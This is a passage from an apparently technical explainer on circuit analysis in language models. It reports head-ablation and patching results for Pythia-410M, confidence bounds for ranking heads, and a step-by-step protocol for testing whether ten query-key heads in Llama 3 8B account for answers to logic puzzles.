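Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the change that remains after zeroing the heads, and $\Gamma$ is the change produced by replacing their outputs with their averages over prompts with the other number of Bs. A perfect set scores 1 on both. The search adds heads one at a time, up to 12, each time choosing the one that most improves the average of the two scores. Because it evaluates each head together with those already chosen, it can account for heads that depend on each other.

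The results for Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, depended strongly on the order of the letters:

| Order of letters | Heads selected | Shrink | Match | Shrink for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the selected heads clearly matter. But removing 12 heads left about a third of the effect when the Cs came first, and removing even the best sets left 8–9%. All other components kept running during these tests, and Li and colleagues warn that a high match score doesn't prove the heads would be sufficient alone.

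Heads chosen for one order often failed on another. With eight heads for each order, match scores across orders ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where a negative score means the patch did worse than no patch. Heads chosen on the letter prompts also had some influence on ordinary language. When the model had to judge which of two claims had support from more reports, removing eight such heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports themselves.

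The paper also proves three bounds, each under its own conditions. The most useful one in practice concerns the initial ranking, which orders heads by their direct effect on the two answer words. With $n$ pairs of prompts and $N$ heads, every measured effect is within

$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/p)}{n}}$$

of its true value with probability at least $1 - p$, where $\nu$ reflects how much the effects vary between prompts. The shortlist is certain to be right, in that case, if the last head on it leads the next by more than $2\eta$. For 384 heads, 95% confidence and a lead of $0.1\nu$, this takes about 7,700 pairs. The bound guarantees the right shortlist by direct effect, but a head that works only through later components may have no direct effect and never reach the shortlist.

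Another bound limits the error in predicting the removal and patching scores from the heads' summed direct effects. If the prediction of each intervention's effect is off by at most 0.2 logits and $\Delta$ is 2, the combined score is off by at most 0.1. The third guarantees that adding heads one by one comes reasonably close to the best possible set, but only if adding a head never makes the set worse. It also applies to a simpler score than the one used in the search. On the search's actual score, 17–31% of the additions that Li and colleagues checked made the set worse. They state that a compact set of heads is not necessarily unique.

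### A protocol for the query–key heads

These methods could be combined to test the ten heads with the best query–key scores in Llama 3 8B:

1. Write down the claim before testing. The candidates are all 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, at every token position. The metric is the logit difference between "true" and "false" at the last token of the prompt, because the query–key score itself comes from a position that the model reaches only after choosing. A reasonable $\varepsilon$ might be 5% of the intact logit difference.
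2. Write about 1,700 new puzzles, half of them with the answer "true", and report the results for each answer separately.
3. Keep only the ten heads and replace everything else, once with the MLP layers running and once without. Then repeat the second version with the ten heads' outputs fixed at their normal values.
4. Remove each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten heads from the model and from the circuit.
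5. With the ten heads in place, remove the outside components one at a time, layer by layer and in random halves. Search for the most damaging group, and confirm any result on fresh puzzles.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with three replacements: averages over puzzles with both answers, outputs from random puzzles, and outputs from matched puzzles with the opposite answer.
7. Compare the removal of all ten heads with the removal of at least 99 random sets from the same layers.
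8. Without selecting new heads, repeat the tests on longer deductions, irrelevant premises, other rules and questions with yes/no answers.
9. Run the same tests on models with planted circuits, leaving out one component each time, to see how often they detect the omission.

On the machine assumed earlier, trying all subsets on 500 puzzles and removing each outside component one at a time on 1,700 puzzles would take about eight hours for each replacement, or about a day for all three. The search for damaging groups has no fixed running time.

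| Outcome | Consequence for the claim that only these heads are responsible |
|---|---|
| The ten heads alone stay within $\varepsilon$, all subsets agree, and no outside group has a larger effect | Supports it for the tested puzzles and replacements, provided that the tests detect planted omissions |
| The same, but only while the MLP layers run | Supports only the claim that no other *heads* contribute |
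| The heads pass with some replacements or rules and fail with others | Weakens it, and limits any remaining claim to the conditions where they passed |
| Removing the heads does no more damage than removing random ones | Weakens it, because even their own contribution is in doubt |
| The answer survives only when the heads' outputs are fixed at normal values | Refutes it, because other components supply what the heads need |
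| Removing an outside group changes the answer by more than $\varepsilon$ on fresh puzzles, with several replacements | Refutes it |
| Outside components matter only once some of the ten heads are gone | Refutes it if backups count as responsible, but not for the ordinary run |

Tulchinskii and colleagues' pruning test can't distinguish the last two outcomes. Step 5 can, because it leaves the ten heads in place and removes other components.
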